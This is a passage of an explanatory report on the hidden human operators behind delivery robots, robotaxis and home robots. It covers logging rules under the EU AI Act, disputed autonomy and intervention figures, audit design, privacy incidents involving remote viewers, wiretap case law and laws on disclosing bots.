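The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor performance. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A postponement in 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act leaves road vehicles mainly to separate legislation, and a home robot is not automatically high-risk.

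For most systems, the Act does not specify what a log entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, where logs must identify the people who checked each match. European legislators have therefore accepted that an automated system's log should sometimes identify the humans involved, but they have not extended this requirement to robots with remote operators.

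In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka made the best-known proposal for robots, that each should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously records what it senses and its internal state. In their view, flying is safe partly because investigators examine accidents thoroughly and in public, so a recorder is of little use without someone whose job is to read it. Winfield and colleagues followed this in 2022 with a draft open standard for social robots. The idea suits the broken glass case well, but it focuses on the robot. A maker would also have to record the operator's inputs and screen, which are often stored on another company's computers in another country.

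Only the German rules in the table expressly cover a remote person's commands and the quality of the connection. They are a reasonable starting point for other machines, though an investigator would also want to know what the supervisor saw.

### The cost to workers and companies

A log detailed enough to clear P-17 of blame also records P-17's work minute by minute. It shows reaction times, mistakes and pauses, which a manager could use to rank operators or dismiss the slowest. A pseudonym protects the worker from the robot's owner, but not from an employer who holds the list of names. A union or an independent custodian could hold that list instead and release a name only after an accident or a complaint. The company could also delete the detailed entries for uneventful sessions after six months and bar managers from using them in performance reviews before then.

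Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict, because cockpit voice recorders pick up pilots' private conversation along with the evidence. Investigators can use the recordings, but US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release them to the public. The board may publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

Companies have a plausible case for keeping some of the log secret. Thousands of entries showing what a policy proposed in each situation would help a competitor copy the policy, and the full log would reveal the intervention rate. But an investigator can read all of it in confidence and publish only what bears on the accident. NHTSA already leaves the day of each crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number out of its public data.

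The claim is much weaker for a short account of how a crash happened. Tesla argued for a year that publishing its accounts would harm it financially, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs with no obvious damage to their businesses. When Tesla released its 17 accounts, they mostly described inattentive drivers running into its cars. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that the accounts made Tesla's record look better. The crashes involving the fence and the barricade were among the few exceptions.

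## Measuring and auditing how much of the work people do

On 2 December 2026 the South Korean company Woowa Brothers announced that its delivery robots in Seoul travel 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The robots carry orders from a shop in the Gangnam district for the company's delivery app, Baemin. The figure is the company's own and does not come from a study. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports it without defining "intervention".

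On a 1 km trip, the other 0.8% is 8 metres, which might be one stretch across a side street or four nudges of 2 metres each at kerbs and roadworks. Robots get help when they are in difficulty, so these are probably among the riskiest metres of the trip, but they count the same in the percentage as 8 metres of empty pavement. The percentage may also leave out help that a robot receives while standing still. If a robot waits at a crossing until a person clicks "go" and then drives across by itself, a company could count the whole trip as autonomous.

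### Five measures of the same deliveries

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries, each 1 km long and lasting 15 minutes. People intervene twice in each of 40 deliveries, and each time they take 45 seconds and move the robot 10 metres. Every delivery also involves five risky choices, such as when to cross a road, and each intervention settles one of them. In this invented example, the robot covers 99.2% of the distance without help, the same figure as in Seoul.

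| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered without help | 99.2 of 100 km | 99.2% |
| Time spent without help | 1,440 of 1,500 minutes | 96% |
| Risky choices made by the software | 420 of 500 | 84% |
| Deliveries finished without help | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Intervention rate | 80 interventions in 100 km | One every 1.25 km |

All five results are correct, and a company could advertise whichever it preferred. The 60% figure is the most useful for judging how well the robot would manage without its staff, although a two-second confirmation and a ten-minute rescue count equally in it.

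The share of choices is the hardest to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a choice. A delivery robot's learned policy might issue ten movement commands a second, or 9,000 in a 15-minute trip. If each command counts as a choice, a person who tells the robot to cross a busy road has made one choice in 9,000. The measure is useful only if a regulator or standards body first lists the choices that matter.

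Woowa Brothers also said that remote interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of their level when the service began in February 2025. It did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from eight per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that the American company Serve Robotics claimed new software had cut interventions by a third, but does not give the original number either.

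Total human help in Seoul has probably increased. The distance the robots drove by themselves each month grew 125-fold, from 56 km to more than 7,000 km, while the average distance per order grew by 17%. That implies about 107 times as many deliveries. With interventions per delivery at one-eighth of the old rate, there would be about 13 times as many interventions. People now account for about 56 km a month.

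The number of robots per operator has risen too, from two or three at the start to more than ten in April 2026 and more than 20 now, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). One person could therefore cover roughly the whole fleet. But operators used to watch the robots continuously, and now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Some of the improvement may come from this change and not from better software, since a person who isn't watching cannot step in unprompted.

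In August, Kim Byung-oh, who runs the company's robotics laboratory, told 전 (2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*) that the robots did about 99% of their driving themselves and that the company was still working to reduce the last 1%. Even an increase from 99% to 99.2% would cut the distance that people handle by a fifth.

Rojas's headline, that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk, goes further than the evidence. A four-lane road is about 13 metres across, so steering the robot across even one per kilometre would exceed the 8 metres available. Staff might approve every crossing without steering, but neither Lee nor 변 reports that they do.

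### What seven companies would not disclose

The driverless-car companies have published even less. In his letters of 3 February 2026, Senator Markey asked each of the seven companies 14 questions, including how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. The replies arrived between 17 February and 26 March, and none contained a rate.

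| Company | Reply on how often people help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; offered a private briefing |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies' figures are not comparable, and its own is confidential |
| Motional | Described a change in the mix of requests but gave no rate |
| Nuro | Public details could harm security, privacy or its business |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets in general |
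| Waymo | The rate is a trade secret and has fallen; most requests need no answer |
| Zoox | Did not address frequency |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey made this the first finding of its report. The office argued that companies that promise safer roads should tell the public how much their cars depend on people. It was most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's operators can drive the cars.

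Companies can reasonably cite trade secrecy to avoid publishing full logs or requests by city, hour and cause, but competitors would learn much less from a single average of requests per mile for the whole fleet. A regulator could also receive the details in confidence. In its letter, Waymo objected to disclosure in a document that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections", which does not rule out a confidential report. The company also listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gave approximate numbers of both in the same letter.

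May Mobility is right that there is no common definition. Presto's figure of over 95%, for example, counted only interventions by restaurant staff. But companies can publish their definitions next to their figures, and a regulator can set a common one. California's Public Utilities Commission has defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

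Waymo's experience with that definition shows that a good one is hard to write. Waymo told the commission that unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can always be certain the help was necessary. The definition also misses quick help, so a car that receives 50 answers in a day, each within ten seconds, might have no stoppage events.

Waymo claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data from the San Francisco power failure. Three weeks later it voluntarily released the total, which was 1,593 stops across a fleet of 829 cars, or nearly two per car. It maintained its claim over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. The day was unusual, so the total gives little idea of the normal rate, but its release shows that the company can count such events and publish the result.

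Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding its software's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a good reason not to treat every request as an intervention, but it does not justify withholding how many answers agents gave or how many of those changed what a car did. If cars sent 1,000 requests, received 100 answers and changed their plans after 40, all three figures would be useful. The 1,000 would matter for emergency staffing, and the 40 would be closest to what Markey asked for.

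May Mobility points out that its rate keeps changing, which is a reason to date the figure. Waymo says its requests per mile have "materially" fallen, but no one can check this without at least two dated figures. Nuro's security concern is more plausible for its network layout, or for the number of requests that would overwhelm its staff, than for an average rate.

Publishing an intervention rate on its own could reward the wrong behaviour. This may be the best argument against doing so, but none of the companies made it. A company could improve its rate by having its cars request help less often when they are uncertain. For example, a car that drives past a school bus without requesting help has a better rate than one that stops and requests it. The solution is to publish the rate together with crashes, traffic violations and the share of remote answers that were wrong.

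### What staffing figures reveal

An outsider can still put an upper limit on the amount of human help if a company discloses its staffing. In February 2026 Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, more than 3,000 vehicles, more than 400,000 paid trips a week and more than 4 million autonomous miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the agents' time comes to

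70 × 604,800 ≈ 42.3 million agent-seconds a week

42.3 million ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds per trip

42.3 million ÷ 4 million ≈ 10.6 seconds per mile

These are maximums because the calculation assumes that agents spend every second helping cars. In practice, they also wait for requests and do some work unrelated to driving, such as checking that a cabin is clean. The calculation also assumes that 70 is a fair average across day and night, and that nobody outside this group gives the same kind of help. The total excludes Waymo's field crews and rider-support staff.

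The limit is low enough to rule out people secretly driving the fleet. If the cars average 20 mph, a mile takes 180 seconds, so an agent could attend to a car for at most 6% of its driving time. At that speed, the weekly mileage implies that about 1,200 cars are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. The figure of 43 includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair, so it overstates how many an agent might have to help at once.

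The limit shows very little about how often people help. Agents could give at most about one answer per mile if each took 10 seconds, or one every 28 miles if each took five minutes. An outsider also cannot tell how many answers concerned a red light and how many a dirty seat, or how the agents coped at the busiest times. An hour in which hundreds of cars were waiting at dark traffic lights would barely change a weekly average.

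Cruise gave more direct figures in November 2023, after a news report on how often its staff stepped in. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023), he saw little financial benefit in reducing this much further and thought it useful to have people review some situations. A spokesperson added that a remote assistance session occurred every four to five miles. Both figures describe the same fleet, but a headline could give a very different impression depending on which one it used.

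Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. These figures are consistent, because the agents would usually have had enough spare time to answer quickly. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time would keep an agent busy for 30% of a shift, and 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time would keep the agent busy for 80%.

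If Cruise's cars averaged 12 mph, its figures imply 6 to 12 seconds of remote assistance per mile. Waymo's maximum of 10.6 seconds falls within that range. Waymo's cars may well have needed much less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023, but the staffing figures alone are not enough to establish that.

### What TÜV SÜD checked

An auditor with access to a company's records does not need estimates like these. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote-assistance programme and, separately, how it builds the case that its cars are safe. The auditors reviewed Waymo's training and working practices and spent several days at a remote-assistance site. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also considered cybersecurity and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

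TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. This is useful evidence because auditors who watch agents work for several days have a good chance of noticing if any are steering cars, and they can compare the written training rules with what supervisors do.

But the audit covered procedures, and a company could follow good procedures whether its cars needed help every mile or every thousand miles. Waymo's announcement doesn't give an intervention rate, an error rate or the number of sessions examined. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came about two months later. Checking several hundred randomly chosen answers might have uncovered similar mistakes beforehand, although it could easily have missed a rare one.

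Waymo did not say who paid for the audit, but it was presumably Waymo, since companies normally pay for their own certification. That does not make the result wrong, but there is good evidence that such arrangements affect what auditors report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

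### A stronger audit

An audit of how much work people do should start with a random sample of control segments from the company's logs. The auditor should choose the sample after the period has ended, so that the company cannot prepare for it, and compare each sampled log entry with the sensor data and a recording of the operator's screen. If people were involved in 2% of segments, the auditor could estimate that share to within about 0.9 percentage points from a sample of 1,000, or about 0.3 from a sample of 10,000. If the auditor checked 3,000 segments and found none mislabeled, the true error rate would very probably be below one in 1,000.

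Most segments will be uneventful, so the auditor should take a separate, larger sample of the moments when a machine asked for help. A second person could answer each question without seeing the original answer. This would show how often operators are wrong and which questions confuse them.

The companies already have much of what this requires. May Mobility searches a database of its agents' interactions for mistakes, Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo uses a sample of past events to coach its agents. These checks mainly assess whether the worker did the job well, but the same records could also show how much the software depended on the worker.

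An auditor can test whether help was necessary by withholding it. Sampling cannot show this, and Waymo raised the same objection to the stoppage figures. Suppose cars on a closed course, or on public roads with a safety driver on board, send 1,000 requests, and the auditor randomly selects 200 to leave unanswered for one minute. If the cars resolve 150 of those themselves, about 75% of such requests did not need a person within that time, give or take 6 percentage points.

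This test has to exclude situations where waiting would be dangerous, such as when a car has stopped in front of a fire engine. The software may need the most help in those situations, so the test will probably overstate the software's ability. Engineers can examine the excluded cases in simulation by replaying the sensor data without the operator's answer.

Human help is easier to withhold from a home robot or an online service. An auditor could disconnect a robot's operators, leave the robot connected to its policy, and have it clear 200 tables in a test kitchen. For a shopping app, the auditor could lock out the contractors, place 200 orders, and count how many arrive.

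Neither method will detect people whose work never reaches the log. To find them, the auditor needs records that the company keeps for other reasons. Suppose payroll and contractors' invoices show 4,000 hours of operator time in a week, the logs contain 1,000 hours of sessions, and the network records show 1,600 hours of live video going to operators' desks. Breaks, training and waiting could explain most of the difference between 4,000 and 1,600. The company would still have to explain the 600 hours of video that match no session in the log. Even if the operators were only watching, the log should have recorded it.

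The invoices are essential because the operators may work for another company. Waymo, for example, manages its agents in the Philippines through outside vendors. Payments to contractors can also quickly expose a false claim about automation. Prosecutors say Nate's founder restricted access to the company's automation figures, but the bills for hundreds of contractors would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that its software completed more than 90% of orders.

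A regulator should get the full results, including breakdowns by place, time and type of request, while the public gets the overall rates and the definitions behind them. California's utilities commission already lets companies ask to keep part of a report confidential, but they have to identify that part and give a legal basis. The regulator should also choose the auditor and pay the fee from a charge on the industry, as the experiment in Gujarat suggests.

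In January 2026, Waymo proposed to the commission that companies with at least three years of driverless service report once a year instead of every quarter. That would save some work, but a company's software, staffing and service area can change considerably in a year. After a failure like the one in San Francisco, the commission could have to wait many months for routine figures on whether Waymo's changes had reduced its cars' need for help.

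## Privacy when a remote person may be watching

An audit can show how often people help a company's robots, but the owner of the broken glass also wants to know who saw the dining room. The owner can't tell by looking at the cameras whether the pictures go to software or to a stranger.

### What a person adds to a camera

Software that clears a table has to find the plates and may also detect the people sitting there. Unless someone has built it to do so, it won't recognise one of them as a former colleague or tell a friend about their argument. A remote operator can do both without special tools, and can also photograph the screen with a phone, which leaves no trace in the company's records.

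An operator controlling the robot can turn its head towards an open letter or speak through its loudspeaker. In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through them, according to Australia's ABC News. A hijacked humanoid could be more frightening because, unlike the vacuums, it has working hands.

People may also change their behaviour because they can't rule out a watcher. In a study published in 2012, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households for six months. Participants hid some of what they did or did it elsewhere, although many gradually got used to the equipment. They knew that recording was constant, but someone living with a robot that only sometimes has an operator may have to choose between acting as if always watched and risking being seen.

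Stored recordings are arguably a bigger privacy problem than the live operator. An operator sees a room once and forgets most of it, while a recording can be copied, searched, stolen or demanded by a court years later. Suppose an operator helps a robot for one hour a week, and the robot records everything during four hours of daily use. After a year, the operator has seen 52 hours, and the company has stored 1,460 hours that software could search for one person's face in an afternoon.

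Stored data can also end up inside a learned policy. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), warns that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, the training is virtually impossible to undo. A different risk comes from a live operator, who can choose where to look and act on what they see. The two risks overlap, because people often look at recordings that only a machine had processed at first.

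### Recordings that people saw later

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took pictures inside homes, and iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires people around the world to label data. Workers in Venezuela posted some of them in private groups on Facebook and other sites. MIT Technology Review, which published the story in December 2022, obtained 15 screenshots. One showed a young woman on the toilet, and another showed a child lying on a hallway floor.

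iRobot said that the robots were not ordinary consumer products, that the people using them were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements, and that a bright green label on each machine warned of video recording. These were better warnings than most household gadgets carry. Yet nearly a dozen testers later told the magazine that they felt misled about how iRobot would handle their data. A label about recording does not tell anyone that a stranger on another continent will look at the pictures.

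Reuters reported in April 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' car footage through an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described a video of a naked man approaching a car, and another of a car hitting a child on a bicycle, which spread around one office. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters did not obtain the shared images, so its account depends on what the former employees remembered.

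Similar reports about voice assistants appeared in 2019. Bloomberg found that Amazon had thousands of people listening to Alexa recordings to improve the software, and that some shared amusing clips in an internal chat. Two workers in Romania thought they had heard a sexual assault, and said they were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere. The Guardian reported that contractors checking Apple's Siri regularly heard medical details and couples having sex, often because Siri had activated accidentally. Apple suspended the reviews and later resumed them only for users who opted in.

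Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, in a deal made public in January 2025. A year later, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

In all these cases, companies had an ordinary reason to let people see or hear the material, because the software needed correcting. A robot company that trains its policy on its robots' recordings will have the same reason, even after it stops using live operators.

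### What 1X offers with NEO

1X plans to put remote workers into customers' homes openly, through the scheduled sessions mentioned earlier. The company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), reserves these sessions with a 1X "Expert" for chores the robot hasn't learned. NEO is supposed to work autonomously the rest of the time. But when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it before the launch, it did none of its tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025).

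During a session, the worker sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that these workers are based at 1X's headquarters in California, though some of the work may move elsewhere. 1X says its factories can build up to 10,000 robots a year. If each of those robots had one hour-long session a week, 1X would need 250 people working 40 hours a week with no breaks. The cost of employing that many people in California would give 1X a strong reason to hire abroad.

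1X lets owners choose when an operator may take control and has promised to blur people in the operator's view. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can also define no-go areas. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, a catalogue entry, also lists separate approval for every session, masking of private conversations and background checks on operators. Some of these details may be out of date, because the entry lists a different processor from the one 1X now describes.

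A guest could not see any of these protections at work. NEO has rings around its ears that signal its state to people nearby, but 1X's product page lists only battery and attention as examples, not remote control. Unless 1X adds a distinct signal for a connected operator and explains it, a guest can't tell from the rings whether anyone is watching.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", meaning that 1X gets data and improves the robot in return. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that he described privacy as a scale on which owners choose how much to trade for a more useful machine. But in its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, 1X told owners that they could always opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it would not sell their data or build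 profiles of them. An owner who opts out of training might still need an operator to fold the laundry, so the opt-out may limit later use of the video without preventing anyone from seeing it live.

How well these protections work in customers' homes is still unknown. On 30 April, 1X said in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing robots at home, and that the first customers would receive theirs that year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, mentions "initial consumer deployments" without details. A few customers may already have robots, or the profile may be counting employees' homes. Either way, the evidence on privacy consists of promises and demonstrations, with no independent tests of whether the blurring works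 or whether operators follow the rules.

Koetsier also describes 1X employees using a detached NEO head as a smart-home controller. One head, placed above some books, started a film when asked. The head contains cameras, microphones and an internet connection, so a household that used one this way would have a camera facing its living room all day. The household would also lose the warning it gets from hearing a whole robot walk into the room.

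### Who has agreed to be seen

The owner of a NEO can consent to an operator's visit only after learning what it involves. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers who paid the $200 deposit stated that they had read and consented to the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, payments and website visits, but not the robot's cameras, its operators or the people they might see. A deposit paid in October 2025 is therefore not evidence that the buyer agreed to any rules about operator visits. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale later and can cancel before then, so 1X can still explain those rules properly.

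Even if the terms of sale were clear, accepting them would be weak consent to a sudden switch to human viewing. An owner who accepts "occasional remote assistance" in January can't foresee that the robot will get stuck outside the bathroom in March, just as someone steps out of the shower. American courts have limited broad consent of this kind. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee knew that her employer monitored sales calls, but a supervisor also listened to a personal call about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not cover listening to the personal call.

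Scheduled sessions avoid most of this problem because owners know when an operator may be watching. They don't suit a robot like Isaac 0, whose operators may step in for a few seconds when a fold goes wrong. If owners had to give permission before every correction, they would soon press "yes" without looking. A more sensible approach would be to let them approve a limited area and time, such as the laundry table between two and four that afternoon.

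Other people in the house have less choice than the owner. A dinner guest can object, but may have to leave or ask the host to switch off a $20,000 robot. Parents can decide for their own children, but not for a friend's child who comes to play. A cleaner who objects could risk a job they need, and video of their work might help train a robot to replace them. The owner may also be the one watching, because NEO's owners can pilot it from anywhere, which could let them check on a dog or spy on a partner.

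Passers-by have the least choice, because a company cannot get permission from everyone who walks past a delivery robot or a driverless car. The best it can do is collect less data and keep faces out of the operator's view.

Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise and now leads a home-robot start-up, has suggested that consumers often accept privacy trade-offs, citing Airbnb and Uber, according to Crowe. TechRadar's poll of its WhatsApp followers offers some support. Of 870 people who answered, 409 were unsure about a robot learning from data in their homes but still thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. Another 340 called it a total breach of privacy. But a poll of potential buyers can't settle what guests should have to accept, since guests give up the same privacy without benefiting from the robot's housework.

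### When the listener may be software

Wiretap laws restrict listening in on conversations. US federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation has agreed to it, while California requires everyone's agreement if the conversation is confidential. Suppose the owner has agreed to remote listening and is talking to two guests at dinner. Federal law would probably permit the listening. But if the owner leaves the room and the guests keep talking, nobody in the conversation has agreed. In California, the operator would have needed the guests' consent from the start. Silent video usually falls under other laws, such as those against voyeurism.

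Wiretapping laws date from a time when a person did the listening, and *Ambriz v. Google* tests how they apply to software. Misael Ambriz alleged that Google's Cloud Contact Center AI wiretapped his call to Verizon. Inside Class Actions (2024) summarises the allegations. A virtual agent answers first, and if it passes the caller to a human agent, the software keeps recording and analysing the call to advise the human agent. A caller who hears a human voice might reasonably assume that the software is no longer on the call.

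The court dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let Ambriz amend it. On 10 February 2025 it allowed the amended complaint to proceed and accepted that Google could count as a "person" under California's wiretap law (Goodwin, 2025). A judge assumes the allegations are true at that stage, so the court did not find that Google had broken the law.

Much depended on whether Google was a separate listener or part of Verizon's equipment. Under the "extension test", a software supplier counts as equipment, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The "capability test" treats the supplier as a separate listener if it could use the conversation that way. The judge chose the capability test because, ZwillGen notes, another clause of the same law already covers the use of overheard conversations. Whether Google had used call data for its own purposes therefore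 made no difference at this point. The court inferred that it was capable of doing so from its terms, which allowed it to improve its AI models with call data if its business customer agreed.

This test suits systems where it is unclear who or what is listening. A guest who sued a robot company under it might not have to prove that an operator was connected, which only the company's records could show. Keeping the right to train its models on the robot's audio could be enough for a court to treat the company as an outsider to the conversation.

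Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes a case against a supplier of AI telephone agents that was allowed to proceed under the capability test. In January 2026, however, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which concerned AI analysis of calls to dental clinics. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the plaintiff had sued only under the federal law, which has an exception for telephone providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The judge considered improving the AI with call data at least incidental to providing the service, so the exception applied despite much the same capability that had counted against Google. The maker of a robot that overhears people in a kitchen would find this exception harder to use, because the robot is not providing them with a telephone service.

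*Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 appeal about software that recorded a visitor's activity on a shopping website, created another obstacle to privacy lawsuits. The court held that routine tracking did not cause enough harm for a federal lawsuit when it collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that this ruling could defeat Ambriz's case and others like it. The ruling would be much less of a threat to a lawsuit by a guest whose private conversation an operator overheard.

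Google's case was still unresolved in August 2026. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' latest argument, that Google can't rely on consent derived from the privacy policies of the companies people called. If the court agrees, robot companies may not be able to rely on an owner's signature to cover guests. An appeals court may have to settle the matter, since judges are "all over the map" on online claims under this law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026).

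### Data protection and operators abroad

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must have a specific purpose for collecting data, collect no more than that purpose requires, and limit who can see the data. An operator looking for a dropped fork has a reason to see the floor, but not to browse last week's video. Using the same video to train a policy is a separate purpose, which the company must also explain and justify.

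The GDPR exempts purely household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the robot and processes its video. It may not always cover the owner either. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's highest court held that the exemption did not apply to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. It might not apply to an owner whose robot films the street through a front window.

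Live viewing from another country can count as exporting data even if the video stays on a European server. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, treats remote access by a separate company outside Europe as a transfer. An outsourced operator in Manila viewing a kitchen in Lyon would therefore need a legal arrangement such as approved contract terms. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so these rules may soon apply to it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, and protection varies by state.

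Neither a contract with an operator abroad nor employing one in California can stop the operator from photographing their screen. In practice, though, an owner may find it harder to sue an operator abroad, and another country's police or courts may be able to demand the data.

### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Session approval | An operator connecting without the owner's knowledge | Misuse during an approved session; guests who were never told |
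| Blurring | Easy recognition of faces | Recognition by voice, or from letters and family photographs |
| No-go areas | Close views of bedrooms and bathrooms | Views through an open door |
| Limited views | An operator seeing more than the task needs | Misuse of whatever remains in view |
| Indicator light | Secret live viewing, for people who know the signal | Later viewing of recordings |
| Access log that owners can read | Repeated snooping that nobody notices | A first look, or a photograph of the screen |

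Blurring is the hardest of these to judge from a demonstration. Suppose a guest is in view for ten minutes at 30 frames a second, and the software correctly blurs the face in 99% of frames. That leaves 180 clear frames, or six seconds of video, and one good frame may be enough to recognise someone. EarthRovers, whose customers drive small robots through public places by remote control, says its blurring works best on faces within about 2 metres, so a person further away may still be recognisable.

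Where the blurring happens also matters. If the robot blurs the video before sending it, the operator's company never receives a clear picture of the session. If the company blurs it only on the operator's screen, a clear copy may remain on a server, where someone else could see it. Software that blurs everyone only has to find faces, but software that blurs guests and leaves the family visible has to recognise whose face it is. Laws on biometric data may then apply. According to TechRadar, such a law prevented Sony from selling its Aibo robot dog, which recognises family members, in Illinois.

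A limited view can protect people better than blurring, because the operator never receives the rest of the room. When doing laundry, the robot could send only the part of the picture around its hands. This becomes risky when the robot moves, because the operator might not see a child running towards it. The robot could then briefly widen the view and record that it had done so.

Access logs work mainly by making misuse likely to be discovered. In a 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, the Federal Trade Commission said that one employee had watched thousands of videos from at least 81 women's cameras in 2017, including cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had given every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to customers' videos. Another employee eventually noticed the misuse, but Ring could not tell how many other people had done the same because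 it had not monitored who watched which videos. It agreed to pay $5.8 million.

If those women could have seen a list of every viewing, the first to check it could have raised the alarm. A useful list for a robot's owner would give the time, the reason and the rooms in view for each viewing, whether by a live operator or by someone who opened a recording later. It should also show whether blurring was on. Motive's *North America Privacy Blurring*, a guide to cameras for vehicle fleets, describes logs of every blurring action, which the company keeps for at least 12 months.

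Owners don't necessarily need the operator's name. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's highest court held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. The same rule would work for a home robot, and the log could give each operator a pseudonym so that an owner could notice if the same one kept returning. The dinner guest could also ask the company for that evening's entries, but would first have to know that someone might have been watching.

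## Telling people whether a human or a machine is acting

Most disclosure laws deal with software that passes for a person. They require a chatbot to identify itself as software and rarely mention people who work behind something that looks like a machine. A disclosure law could cover that case too, for example by making a robot's maker tell a dinner guest that a remote operator may be watching.

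### Laws that make software identify itself

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has forbidden anyone to use a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law does not stop a company from presenting a human worker as a chatbot, because it covers only deception about a bot's artificial identity.

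California's bot law is also hard to apply to an account that people and software share. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot*, studied a telecommunications company's chat service in which the average conversation contained about six messages from the chatbot and one from a worker. Software sent about 86% of the replies, which a court might or might not consider "substantially all" of them. The law has no rule for when a person takes over from software, or software from a person. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

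Under Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers generally has to disclose this only when a consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to a person or to AI. Members of licensed professions must also disclose it at the start of certain high-risk exchanges, such as those in which the software collects health data and gives medical advice. The law defines generative AI partly by its "limited or no human oversight", so a service whose workers check every reply might fall outside it. The law also does not require a worker hidden behind a service to answer honestly when a customer asks the same question.

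Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules did not change this date. It only gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

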